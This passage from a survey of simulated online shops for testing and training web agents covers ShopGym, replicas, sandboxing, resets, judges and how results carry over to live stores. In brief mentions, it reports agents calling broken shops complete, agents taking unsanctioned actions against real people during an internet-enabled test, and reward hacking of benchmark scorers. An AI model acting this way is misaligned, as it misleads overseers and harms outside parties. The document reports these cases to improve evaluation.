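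WebForge checks a purchase with a code that the site computes from everything the agent has done. The agent reports the code at the end, and the evaluator only has to compare it with the correct one. If the agent has filled the cart wrongly, it gets a different code that looks just as genuine.

The best model Yuan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, solved 75.9% of the tasks. Consumer transactions tied with content moderation as the hardest subject, with an average of 48.3% across 14 model set-ups. WebForge depends partly on real websites, because its building agent searches them for design ideas, pictures and product information.

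*WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) generates sites from documents such as user manuals. Coding agents write the application while browser agents try to use it, and the system repeats this until the site and its tasks work. It produced 10 sites with 1,260 tasks. Agents do notably worse on these tasks than on hand-built tests. This may be because the tasks are realistically complex, but faulty tasks would also lower the scores.

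The project's code page, web-arena-x's *WebArena-Infinity* (2026), includes a site called "gmail" and manuals for Linear, a program for managing software projects. These sites imitate named products, so they are close to replicas even though no agent explored the originals. A manual describes functions that a screenshot cannot show, such as what a setting does, but it is probably a poorer guide to the exact layout.

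### What a replica adds

The clearest advantage of a replica is that it lets an agent practice for one particular site. An agent that will be used only on Amazon can learn Amazon's menus on a copy, but not on an invented shop. The advantage is smaller for an agent that has to shop anywhere, because it needs to see many different layouts.

A replica's builder can also check it against the original. If Omnizon's checkout lacks a step, anyone can find the omission by comparing it with Amazon's. The builder of an invented shop has only a general idea of what shops are like. A replica can preserve a real company's awkward choices, such as a filter hidden in an odd place, which a language model designing a typical shop might never produce.

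Cost is hardly a reason to choose between copying websites and generating new ones. InfiniteWeb, which generates new ones, advertises a price of $1.93 per site, close to the figures for VeriEnv and WebAnything.

The main objection to replicas is that they may copy only the easy part. Microsoft makes this argument in support of its own system, which generates working applications from a few example scenarios. *Echoverse* attributes the difficulty of important software to permissions, shared data and records of past changes, which a shallow copy leaves out. In a shop, for example, cancelling an order might return the item to stock and restore the customer's voucher, which screenshots would not show. According to *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), agents trained in shallow sites did worse than agents with no such training. Microsoft has an interest in this result, but it fits the WebHarbor comparison,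 in which a replica's appearance also didn't match how well it worked.

A replica seems most worthwhile when the agent is meant for the copied site and the replica reproduces the site's back-end behavior as well as its pages. For general shopping ability, an invented shop that works well may be just as useful. The cleanest test would be to train one agent on a replica and another on an equally functional invented shop, then try both on the original site and on unfamiliar stores.

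### Companies that sell replicas

AI companies pay start-ups to build replicas. The Star names three such start-ups: AGI, Plato and Matrices. AGI had raised $10 million from Menlo Ventures and other investors by late 2025. Plato's founder, Robert Farlow, wants to go beyond single websites and reproduce all the software a person uses in a job, so that an AI system can learn the whole job.

Research on these replicas overlaps with business. Employees of AGI and Plato helped create REAL, and some start-ups put replicas on the public internet to advertise to large AI companies. Amazon, which Omnizon imitates, is among the companies they hope to attract.

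Most of the trade is private, so outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the sites. One supplier, Turing, describes in *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training* a client's detailed specification for a food-delivery site and a retail site. The retail site had to handle local stock, returns, guest checkout and carts that mix delivery with pickup, and to include existing customers with saved payment methods. This is a supplier's account of its own work, but it suggests that at least one buyer cared about how the sites worked as well as how they looked.

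## Generating an anonymised shop from a live storefront

Like the replica builders, ShopGym starts from real websites, but it keeps only their structure. It explores a live shop, called the seed storefront, and generates an anonymised shop with similar menus, filters, page layouts and prices, but with an invented brand and products. The first three anonymised shops sell clothing, cookware and electronics hardware, and Savadikar and colleagues have since generated seven more.

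A coding agent can also write a plausible shop without looking at a real one. For *Weblica* (2026), an AI generated more than 2,800 websites this way, but they were similar in style and content until the researchers varied the categories and visual styles they asked for. Exploring live shops is another way to add variety, and it supplies details that a language model might not invent, such as a "Load more" button that adds all the remaining products at once.

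ShopGym works in two phases. In the exploration phase, AI agents visit the seed storefront and write a specification of its layout, functions and statistics. In the generation phase, other agents build a shop from the specification alone, without access to the live site or any saved pages.

Savadikar and colleagues split the work because the whole job would be very long for a single agent, and hard to control and debug. The split also leaves only exploration dependent on the live web and lets a person edit the specification before building starts. A researcher could, for example, replace the "Load more" button with numbered pages, generate a second shop and test whether agents do worse on it.

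### Exploring the live shop

A program that uses no AI first downloads the home page, site map, policy pages, public catalogue and the pages that handle search and the cart. A planning agent reads these files, browses the shop briefly and divides the rest of the exploration into tasks. For one cookware store, it wrote eight tasks and ranked them by priority, with the home page at the top and pop-ups and chat windows at the bottom. It also listed what it had left out, such as an age check, which the store didn't appear to have.

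A new browsing agent then carries out each task. The agent assigned to the cart had to add a product, record how the cart looked empty and full, change the quantity and look for a discount-code box. The agents interact with the shop but don't buy anything. Each one saves screenshots and other evidence, then describes what it found in prose and in a structured list.

Browsing corrected some of the planner's expectations. The plan included inspecting a chat window, but the agents found none. It also called for an agent to type "s" and "pan" into the search box and record the products that appeared, but the box showed a fixed list of links whatever the customer typed. A shop built from the downloaded files alone might have got both details wrong.

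The browsing agents have instructions to leave out brand names, product names, people's names and full web addresses as they write. No later step removes identifying details, so anonymity depends on the agents following these instructions and on the remaining details, such as a celebrity chef's endorsement, not revealing which store it is. Finally, a language model merges the prose into one manual, and an ordinary program merges the lists.

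### What the specification contains

Savadikar and colleagues published the cookware store's full specification, which has three parts: a manual, a list of functions and a set of statistics.

The manual describes the shop in ordinary language, from its "bold, chef-endorsed" tone to the links at the bottom of each page. The home page has 16 sections in a set order, starting with a silent looping video and ending with a newsletter form. A collection page (a page for one group of products, such as knives) initially shows 24 products in three columns. Customers can filter them only by availability and by whether they are on sale, and can sort them in eight ways. The cart slides out from the right and has no box for a discount code.

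The generated shop should also leave out features that the original lacks. If the original cart has no field for a discount code, an agent that expects one should have the same difficulty in the generated shop.

The list of functions repeats many of these facts in machine-readable form. It records that the cart is a "drawer", that collection pages use "load_more" and that the store has a cookie banner but no age check. An entry is "null" if exploration has not settled the question, such as whether customers can change the currency.

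The statistics describe the size and shape of the catalogue:

| Statistic | Cookware store |
|---|---|
| Products | 164 |
| Collections | 50 |
| Products in a collection | Average 15.4, median 8, maximum 179 |
| Prices | $0.98 to $5,499, median $59.99 |
| Products with a choice of options | 7.3% |
| Levels in the menu | 2 |
| Information pages | 7 |

Two of these counts conflict, since the largest collection has 179 products and the whole store has only 164. The counts may come from different sources, or the program may have missed some products. The error probably does little harm in this case, but the agents that build the shop can't go back to the live store to check.

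### Merging several shops

ShopGym can also combine several seed storefronts. It explores each one and writes a separate specification for it, then a language model merges these into one. If one store sells clothes with a size guide and another lets customers filter by price, the generated shop could have both features. An agent can therefore encounter more kinds of pages and controls in the generated shop than in any one of the originals.

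When a language model merges shops, it may combine features that no real merchant would use together. A tester cannot find this mistake by comparing the result with one live store, because the merged shop has no single original.

### Inventing the catalogue

The generation phase begins with the shop's data. Seven requests to a language model produce the brand's identity, basic facts about the store, the information pages, the policies, the collections, a bare list of products and the menu. Further requests fill in the products' descriptions and options, one batch at a time within each collection. A collection of n products in batches of B takes n/B requests, rounded up, so 45 products in batches of 20 would take three.

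The language model also writes a short text description of each product image. Agents that work from the accessibility tree need these descriptions because they can't see the pictures. An image generator can supply the pictures. An ordinary program then checks the format of the data and tests whether the shop's server can deliver it.

The invented catalogue does not follow the specification exactly. For example, the chef's knives in the generated cookware shop come in two handle colours, although the seed storefront's statistics list no colour option. The products should still make more sense than the filler on VeriEnv's copied sites. But a language model probably writes tidier listings than real sellers do, so these shops may give agents less practice with confusing titles and missing details than WebShop does.

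### Building and checking the shop

A planning agent turns the specification into an ordered list of building tasks. The shop's frame and home page come first, followed by the collection pages, product pages, cart, search and filters, and policy pages. A coding agent takes the next unfinished task, along with the catalogue, the code so far and the relevant part of the specification. It edits the code, runs quick checks and stops.

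Several checkers then examine the result:

- Ordinary programs test whether the code compiles, the pages load, the menus reach the right places and the cart works.
- A language model judges the quality of the work and whether it is consistent with the rest of the shop.
- Another agent opens the shop in a browser and looks for visual and functional faults.

The checkers write down what is wrong, and the next coding agent uses their notes to fix it. This cycle can run up to 30 times. At the end, the system checks the whole shop for remaining defects.

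Anthropic has described a similar division of labour for building large applications, in which one agent plans, one writes the code and one evaluates it. WebAnything's results with a separate verifier also support dividing the work.

Savadikar and colleagues recorded 114 faults that the checkers caught while ShopGym generated the seven additional shops, or about 16 per shop. Of these, 88 concerned appearance or quality, such as a layout that did not fit the screen. The other 26 were functional: 13 broken pages or links, eight faults in the cart and five gaps in the menus. The code always compiled. In three runs, the system had trouble reading its own building plan, but every run produced a working shop after 17 to 26 cycles.

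VeriEnv, by comparison, lost more than a quarter of its candidate sites, often because of basic faults. ShopGym's seven shops are too few to establish a failure rate, and people also inspected and corrected them. Still, the result suggests that repeated checking by separate agents prevents many of the failures that Chae and colleagues reported.

The checkers can't catch every kind of mistake, because they never see the seed storefront. If a browsing agent describes a filter wrongly, the coding agent will build the wrong filter and the checkers will accept it. WebAnything can return to the live site when its records are unclear, but ShopGym doesn't allow this, in order to keep the original store's content out of the generated one.

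### Why each cycle starts with a new agent

Each coding agent works through one cycle, and the next one starts with no memory of that work. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its work tends to get worse as the window fills. Savadikar and colleagues saw this while developing ShopGym, when agents reported that partly broken shops were complete.

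A new agent reads the current code and the checkers' latest notes, but not its predecessors' reasoning or failed attempts, so the text it has to consider doesn't keep growing. If a cycle fails, the system can also start another from the saved code.

Programmers call this technique the Ralph loop. Thoughtworks' *Ralph loop* (2026) describes its basic form, in which a program repeatedly gives an agent the same instructions, each time with an empty context window, until the code matches the specification. It reports that this avoids the loss of quality but uses many more tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. Some of the extra tokens are used because each new agent has to read the code again.

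The benefit may shrink as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as its context window filled up, and that clearing the window solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't behave this way, so clearing the window became unnecessary. The first version of ShopGym used a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, for most of its agents. A single agent working for longer might now build a shop just as well, perhaps for less money.

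### How similar and how varied the shops are

Language models do not produce the same output each time, so Savadikar and colleagues generated a furniture shop three times from one specification. Across the three versions, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 2.9% for the number of distinct page states and 7.7% for the number of links between them. Three language models also compared screenshots of the shops and rated their similarity at an average of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

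The versions differ slightly, and a difference as small as a filter in another place could change whether an agent completes a task. Researchers comparing agents should therefore share the finished shop as well as its specification.

Shops generated from different specifications vary much more. Across the ten anonymised shops, the home pages have between 238 and 1,462 elements, and the collection pages have between 0 and 93 checkboxes. Customers choose product options from drop-down lists in two of the shops and with buttons or colour samples in five. Two shops have no explicit filters.

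Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that these ranges don't prove the shops require different abilities. The shops are probably also alike in ways the figures don't capture. The task generator looks for collections, products and policies at Shopify-style web addresses, so an agent trained in these shops may learn habits that don't work on Amazon.

### Writing the tasks

ShopGym's task generator, ShopGuru, uses the finished shop's data to write tasks that test seven skills:

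- finding a product by its exact title
- finding a substitute for a product
- going to a collection and adding any item to the cart
- filtering a collection
- finding the shipping policy
- finding the returns policy
- completing a longer shopping trip that combines several of these skills.

Fixed rules generate the first six kinds of task. For the searches, a program picks products from the catalogue, with no more than one of each type, and skips gift cards and anything out of stock. For browsing, it chooses collections with at least three products and avoids general ones such as "sale". For filtering, it looks up the options of the products in that collection. A task to find black items in a clothing shop's hat collection, for example, makes sense only if at least one hat is black, even if many of the shop's other products are.

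A language model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, writes the longer shopping trips. It receives the shop's real collections, products and policies, eight example tasks and a list of 14 kinds of behaviour. It should cover at least ten of these kinds if the shop allows it. In one example, a customer with several pets adds dog food and cat litter to the cart, then increases the litter to two units. In another, set in a Lithuanian shop, the agent has to read a banner about free delivery and add a second product to take the total over €49. In a third, the agent has to apply a filter that will probably give few or no results, then clear it and try another.

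The language model must also follow rules that make the tasks easier to judge. Each trip must end in a definite state, such as a cart with certain items in it, and can't involve logging in or paying, because the shop has no login and only a mock checkout. The instruction must use the shop's exact names. A customer looking for new arrivals would probably not know that the clothing shop calls them "Fresh Drops", but the instruction gives the agent that name. This makes the tasks somewhat easier than the shopping they are meant to represent.

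Savadikar and colleagues used 224 tasks in their original study, spread over six shops.

### Rejecting impossible tasks

Generated tasks often contain mistakes. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 generated web environments in six subject areas and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible at first. After the researchers' system checked and repaired the sites and tasks, 94.8% were feasible.

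ShopGym has a validator, an ordinary program that checks every task against the shop's data. It applies seven rules:

| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| The success check names a collection that does not exist | Error |
| The success check names a product that does not exist | Error |
| No product in the collection matches the filter | Error |
| The instruction contains the answer | Error |
| The agent must choose an option that the product lacks, such as a colour for a gift card | Warning |
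| The product isn't in the collection named in the task | Warning |
| The success check names an information page that does not exist | Warning |

If the language model writes a faulty task, the validator returns it with a description of the problem, and the model rewrites only that task. This applies to every problem in the table except the missing information page, which may be at a different address. The model gets two rounds of corrections. If an error remains, the system stops, and a person has to generate the tasks again or write replacements. Savadikar and colleagues report that two rounds removed all the errors for most shops.

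Some impossible tasks could still get through, because only errors stop the system. For example, a task that asks for the colour of a gift card might remain if the model failed twice to correct it.

The validator also reads the shop's data without opening its pages, so it can confirm that a collection contains black products but not that customers can filter by colour. When a collection has no suitable option, the task generator uses brand or product type instead, on the assumption that every shop has filters for these. But the cookware store only has filters for availability and sales.

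The wording of some tasks reduces the problem. The chef's knife task, for example, makes the colour filter optional. A filtering task in the clothing shop counts as complete even if the filter returns no products, but an agent could then pass when the filter is broken. Trying each task in the shop, as WebForge does, would be a more reliable check.

### What a shop costs

Building a shop with ShopGym and GPT-5.5 costs about $60 in model charges. The generation phase takes two to three hours and accounts for $46 to $48 of that. Exploration presumably accounts for most of the rest.

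Savadikar and colleagues also ran the generation phase once with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it:

| Generation phase | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $46–48 | $8.47 |
| Tokens | 17–18 million | 37.8 million |
| Time | 2–3 hours | 4.5 hours |

GLM-5.2 cost 82% less even though it used about twice as many tokens, because each token was much cheaper. The $8.47 excludes exploration. If exploration still cost $12 to $14, a complete shop would cost a little over $20.

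The shop built by the cheaper model worked and had a similar structure to the three that GPT-5.5 had built from the same specification, but it looked different. Its visual similarity to the group of four was 0.62, compared with 0.89 for the GPT-5.5 shops. Part of this gap is expected, because GPT-5.5 built three of the four. The differences were greatest on the cart and search pages, which many tasks use, so a tester should check these pages before relying on the cheaper model.

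People still have to inspect the shops and correct the remaining faults. This took 60 minutes per shop for the first three, 30 minutes for the next three and about 10 minutes for seven more. Savadikar and colleagues attribute the improvement to turning each recurring fault into a new automatic check. The time could rise again for very different stores, which might have faults that the existing checks do not cover.

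ShopGym is still expensive compared with other generators such as VeriEnv, which costs about $5 per usable site. For a test with ten shops, the difference is only a few hundred dollars, which is small next to the cost of the researchers' time. For training on thousands of shops, the difference would matter a lot, and a cheaper model or a simpler method would be more attractive.

### Anonymised shops and twin shops

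Savadikar and colleagues also generated three twin shops. Unlike an anonymised shop, a twin keeps the live store's real product data. Another checking agent compares the twin with the live store to make sure that its appearance and structure match. The researchers replace the store's name, locations and contact details with invented ones, so they sometimes call the twins "anonymized" as well. Here, "anonymised shop" means only a shop whose products are also invented.

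| | Anonymised shop | Twin shop |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and contact details | Invented | Invented |
| Products | Invented | Real |
| Appearance | Based on a written description | Matched to the live store |
| Main use | Testing and training agents | Comparing results with the live store |

The twins exist because a fair comparison with a live store needs the same task in both. An agent can look for the same jacket in a live store and its twin, but an anonymised shop's products are invented, so the live store doesn't have them. Savadikar and colleagues therefore used the twins to compare agents' success rates with those on live shops. The anonymised shops have different products and resemble the originals less closely, so a close match between a twin and its live store doesn't guarantee an equally close match for an anonymised shop.

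The anonymised shops are easier to share. Savadikar and colleagues have put three of them online for anyone to try, and say that the brands, products, descriptions and images in the material they release are invented.

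## Isolating, resetting and checking a simulated shop

Researchers often call a simulated shop "sandboxed", but the word can mean several things. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a test environment that depends on nothing outside itself and can return to a chosen starting state. A shop can have either property without the other. For example, it could reset perfectly but email real customers, or have no outside connections but keep the last agent's cart.

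It is clearer to treat four properties separately:

| Property | What it means | How builders achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent's actions have no effect outside the shop | Block the network, disable login, mock the checkout |
| Reset | Every run starts from the same state | Restore the database or clear the browser's stored data |
| Determinism | The same action in the same state always gets the same response | Fix the data, the clock and the random seeds |
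| Inspection | The tester can see what the agent changed | Query the shop's data after the run |

### Isolating the shop and the browser

An agent acts through a browser, so the tester has to isolate both the shop and the browser. The shop must not charge a card, send a parcel or email a real person, and the browser must not be able to reach a live site.

ShopGym disables login and mocks the checkout, imitating the payment step without sending the order to a payment company or a warehouse. The agent therefore has no account to misuse and cannot spend money. Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, their tasks leave out everything that requires a login or follows a payment, such as returning a faulty item.

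A shop can include these steps safely if it has no outside connections. The customer in WebArena is already logged in and can place orders, but these orders stay in the shop's own database. Agents can also complete a purchase in Omnizon, REAL's imitation of Amazon, where the order stays in the browser. Garg and colleagues use invalid payment details in some REAL tasks to test whether the agent notices and reports the problem.

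The browser is harder to isolate, because most agents depend on a language model that runs on a company's servers. The tester can't disconnect the computer, but can let the harness contact the model while blocking the browser from every address except the shop's. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) similarly restrict agents in WebStep, a set of 10 simulated websites that includes shops. They disable Google searches and visits to other sites, and end each task before it reaches a critical step. Agents in WebArena can still look things up under such restrictions, because it includes an offline copy of English Wikipedia and its own map.

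REAL is a difficult case because agents reach its sites over the open internet, as *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, notes. Garg and colleagues say REAL's controlled setting eliminates safety risks. That is fair for purchases on Omnizon, but a browser that can open Omnizon can also open Amazon unless the tester prevents it. D'Oro and colleagues nevertheless rate REAL as fully sandboxed.

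ShopGym's three sample shops are on the public web too. One of the project's agents has a command for opening any web address, so a mock checkout alone would not stop it from reaching a real store. A tester can also run the shops locally and block the browser from reaching anything else.

Public hosting also makes testers dependent on the host, who can change or remove a site. For example, when AGI took United's logo off its FlyUnified replica, the page changed for every tester at once, while a local copy would have stayed the same.

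Testing agents with internet access can affect real people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately enabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

A shopping task gives an agent much less reason to attack anyone, but the tester still shouldn't rely on the agent to stay inside the shop. Telling the agent that it is offline isn't enough either. Anthropic found four incidents in which its model Claude had been told it was offline, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Before the test begins, a tester can check that outside pages are blocked by trying to open one from the agent's browser.

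### Returning to the same starting state

WebArena keeps each website in a Docker container, a package that holds the site's software and data together. To reset the shop, the tester deletes the running container and starts a new one from the original copy, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues say that tasks that only ask for information don't need a reset, but resetting after every run is safer because the agent might add an item to the cart by mistake while looking up its price.

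REAL keeps its carts and orders in the browser, so its harness only has to open a new browser for each task.

VeriEnv's copied sites contain random-looking data, such as products, that a program generates from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same data, but some of VeriEnv's resets did not preserve the seed, so the site received new data while the judge kept the old answers.

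Suppose the task is again to find the cheapest product in stock on the copied CVS site, and the judge checks for the $9.99 vitamin gummies. If the new data includes something cheaper, an agent will fail for correctly reporting it.

Chae and colleagues report that this fault was the most common cause of errors by VeriEnv's judges, which were correct only 76% of the time. That figure comes from just 30 site-and-task pairs, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The people checking also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their yes-or-no ratings had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

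The seed problem is easy to correct, because running each task's answer-finding program again after a reset reveals any mismatch.

### Running many copies at once

Agents that share one shop can interfere with each other. If one agent deletes a product review while another is counting the reviews, the second agent's count may be wrong through no fault of its own. Simultaneous runs therefore need separate copies of the shop, unless all changes stay in each agent's browser, as they do in REAL.

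Separate copies need much less storage when the shop is small. Savadikar and colleagues report that a ShopGym shop takes up about 600 megabytes and WebArena about 60 gigabytes. Part of the difference comes from WebArena's large catalogue. A thousand full copies would need 0.6 terabytes for ShopGym and 60 terabytes for WebArena. Containers on the same machine can share files that don't change, but each additional machine needs its own copy of those files.

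In a preliminary trial, Savadikar and colleagues ran 24 agents at a time, with the shops spread over four machines, and completed 192 runs in about 25 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 runs would take about 22 hours. Each of the 24 parallel slots handled eight runs on average, so a one-minute reset after every run would have added about eight minutes to the trial.

Zhou and colleagues considered the time needed to reset WebArena small because the agent's language model takes much longer. That is reasonable for a test that runs each of 812 tasks once. Training may need many thousands of runs, often in parallel, which makes both reset time and storage significant. The ShopGym trial shows that the machines can handle such a load, but it did not include a complete training experiment.

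### Identical responses to identical actions

Even after a perfect reset, a shop may behave differently from one run to the next. It might recommend products at random or end a sale at midnight. REAL avoids this by fixing its data, dates and time zones. In WebStep, rules calculate the site's next state from its current one and the agent's action, and the page displays the result. REAL's content is just as predictable, but its loading times still depend partly on the internet connection.

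Even in a deterministic shop, an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, because its own behavior can vary between runs. Even three runs, the number used in ShopGym's internal harness, give little information about an agent's performance on a single task.

D'Oro and colleagues recommend expressing this uncertainty with the Wilson score interval. If an agent succeeds in all three runs, the usual textbook formula gives a success rate of 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval gives a more sensible range for three runs, from about 44% to 100% at 95% confidence.

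Determinism also makes it possible to score well from memory. If a task always starts in the same state and the shop always responds in the same way, a recording of one successful run will succeed every time. D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated this with a small program that repeats a leading model's successful actions without looking at the screen:

| Test | Leading model | Program that repeats its actions |
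|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop computer tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with varied starting states) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The program can beat the model because it needs only one success to copy. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds half the time has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The program would therefore average 87.5% on such tasks, compared with the model's 50%.

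The same reasoning applies to any simulated shop with a fixed starting state and fixed responses, although none of these three tests is a shop. In practice, the greater danger is that a model's training data included solutions to the tasks. The model's score would then overstate how well it can shop in an unfamiliar store.

D'Oro and colleagues' DigiWorld varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen. Other researchers can still repeat a test if the tester records the seed for each version of the shop, because the seed lets them recreate that exact version. ShopGym allows a simpler kind of variation, in which a tester uses many different shops but keeps each one fixed.

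### Inspecting what the agent did

A tester who controls the shop can inspect its underlying data as well as its pages. WebArena's checking programs, for example, can query the site's database or software for the information they need. REAL has a URL that shows everything that has changed since the run began, so a developer can see what an agent put in the cart.

WebStep records the agent's whole route as well as the result. Some tasks include decoy products that have the same title, price and category as the correct one and differ only in a detail shown on the product page, such as the seller or delivery terms. The record shows whether the agent opened the correct product's page before making its choice.

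This can reveal differences that overall success rates don't show. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, completed similar shares of WebStep's tasks, 37% and 34%. UI-TARS found the correct item more often, in 49% of tasks compared with 43%, but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish the task correctly once it had found the item (79% compared with 74%). Chung and colleagues argue that developers can use such results to see which skill to improve.

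Even when a simulated shop can be inspected, the judge may not take full advantage of this. ShopGym's judge, GPT-5, also has to score runs on live shops, where it can't access the merchant's database. In the project's internal harness, it relies largely on the agent's log. If the agent clicked the wrong button but believed it had added the right product, the mistake might not appear in the log. The other harness also gives GPT-5 the cart history and screenshots, which should make such errors easier to catch. Savadikar and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5's verdicts agree with human ones.

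### Programs and language models as judges

Yuan and colleagues cite BrowserArena, a study in which GPT-4o judged records of agents' runs and agreed with people only 68% of the time.

| Judge | What it decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in WebArena | Whether an answer means the same as the reference answer | 39 of 40 |
| Language models in ComboShoppingBench | Whether a basket satisfies an open-ended request | About 97% |
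| Language model in DeepShop | Whether the run succeeded overall | 86% |
| Programs in VeriEnv | Whether the agent completed the task | 76% |
| GPT-4o in BrowserArena | How well an agent's run went | 68% |

The figures come from different tasks and samples, so they don't show which judge is best. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Still, language models seem most reliable when the question is narrow. In WebArena, GPT-4 only had to compare two short answers, and often to recognise the same date or duration in another format. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, it made no errors on 900 dates and 900 durations. Judging a whole shopping trip is harder, because the model has to follow many pages and work out which actions mattered.

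A program always gives the same verdict on the same evidence, and anyone can read its rules. Chae and colleagues consider it a more reliable basis for training than a language model's judgment. But their 76% figure shows that a program can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Programs can also be too rigid. REAL's data check requires exact matches, so it could reject a sensible solution that the task's writer did not foresee. *WAREX* used REAL's language-model judge instead, on the grounds that it was more accurate than the data check. This is one team's stated reason, not a measured comparison, but it suggests that programs may not always be better.

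For shopping, it makes sense to have a program check the facts, such as the products, quantities and prices in the cart. A language model can assess anything that depends on meaning, such as whether the agent answered the customer's question.

### Flaws in scoring

Scoring can fail even when the shop works properly. D'Oro and colleagues cite audits that found ways to get near-perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving the tasks, and evidence that such exploitation is already widespread. Garg and colleagues similarly say that agents in WebArena can use shortcuts that a real site would not offer, though they built a rival test and so have an interest in the comparison.

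A task can also be faulty before the agent begins. It may be impossible, or it may already be complete because the required product is in the cart. D'Oro and colleagues examined ten existing tests of computer-using agents, including REAL, and found that none automatically checked every starting state for these problems.

Some builders try to make cheating harder. WebForge encrypts the data stored in its sites and obscures their code, and REAL's organisers check leaderboard entries by hand. A tester can also keep the judge and the answers on a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

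Flaws in scoring do the most damage during training, because an agent that earns a reward by exploiting one is likely to do it again. A rising success rate could then mean that the agent is getting better at shopping or at fooling the judge. Developers can check which by reading a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

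## Whether results carry over to real shops

A claim that simulated shops are realistic can mean three things:

- Their pages and controls resemble those of real shops.
- Agents score about as well in them as in live shops.
- Training in them makes agents better at using live shops.

The claim that a simulated shop looks like a real one and the claim that its results carry over to real shops each need their own evidence. A simulated shop could look realistic but be far too easy. WebShop has only four types of page and looks little like a real store, but its agents did about as well on Amazon as they did in the simulation.

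### How closely the pages match

Savadikar and colleagues compared ShopGym's first three anonymised shops with seven live ones. They counted what an agent has to read and operate, then mapped each shop's page states and the links between them. A page state is a page in one configuration, so a home page with its menu open and the same page with its menu closed are different states.

| Average per shop | Seven live shops | Three simulated shops |
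|---|---|---|
| Levels of nesting in the accessibility tree | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Boxes to type in | 25 | 29 |
| Elements to click | 1,724 | 1,494 |
| Drop-down lists and similar choices | 49 | 42 |
| Links between page states | 314 | 188 |
| Links out of each page state | 13 | 7.6 |

Most of the averages are close between the real and simulated shops, and the number of page states is also similar (22 in one group and 24 in the other). However, the simulated shops have 40% fewer links. Savadikar and colleagues say they deliberately left out real shops' links to outside sites, marketing pages and other extras. This probably makes the simulated shops a little easier, because an agent has fewer irrelevant links on which to waste its limited number of steps.

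The comparison also doesn't pair each simulated shop with the store it came from. It shows that the simulated shops are about as large and complicated as real ones on average, but with only three of them, one unusual shop could change an average considerably. The counts also ignore what the pages say, so a filter with clear labels counts the same as one with confusing labels if both have the same number of checkboxes.

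### How closely the scores match

To compare scores directly, Savadikar and colleagues used the three twin shops, which keep the live stores' real products. GPT-5 attempted matching tasks on each live shop and its twin, with three runs of each. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the live shops and 72.4% on the twins, and took almost the same number of steps (13.1 and 13.3). GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar success rates on both.

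The results for each kind of task are less uniform:

| GPT-5's success rate | Live | Twin | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% | +4.4 |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% | −2.2 |
| Filter a collection | 66.7% | 75.8% | +9.1 |
| Complete a longer shopping trip | 60.4% | 55.6% | −4.8 |
| Find the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% | +22.3 |
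| Find the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.954, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The kinds of task that are hard on the live shops are therefore also hard on the twins. The scores can still differ, since the correlation would be 1 even if every task were 20 points easier on the twins. A high correlation is also easier to get when the tasks range from trivial to very hard, as they do here.

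The overall match is so close partly because differences between tasks cancel out. Filtering and finding policies were easier on the twins, but longer shopping trips were slightly harder. Savadikar and colleagues think the first two were easier because the twins have cleaner page code and shorter policy pages. On a live store, for example, the returns policy may be part of a long page of legal text.

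The policy results may rest on very few runs. All four percentages are multiples of one ninth, which would result from running one task three times in each of three shops. If so, the 22-point gap for returns policies is the difference between four and six successes out of nine. The direction of the gap makes sense, but its size is very uncertain.

### Equal averages, different runs

Although the overall success rates were almost identical, 26.8% of the matched runs had different outcomes. The published percentages imply roughly this pattern for every 100 pairs of runs:

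| | Succeeds on the twin | Fails on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on the live shop** | 59 | 14 |
| **Fails on the live shop** | 13 | 14 |

The agent succeeds on both the live shop and the twin in 59 pairs, on only the live shop in 14, and on only the twin in 13. Its average success rates are therefore nearly equal, with 73 successes on the live shop and 72 on the twin, even though the results differ in 27 pairs.

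Some of this disagreement comes from the agent's own variation between runs. If its chance of completing a task is p in both shops, the chance that two runs will disagree is:

2 × p × (1 − p)

If an agent completes a task half the time, two independent runs of that task will disagree 50% of the time. If it completes the task 90% of the time, they will disagree 18% of the time. Suppose the agent has an 82% chance of success on 89% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It would then succeed about 73% of the time, and about 26% of its paired runs would disagree, even if the two shops were identical. The 26.8% disagreement rate therefore doesn't show that the twins are poor copies. Measuring how often two runs on the same live shop disagree would show how much of that rate is due to the copying.

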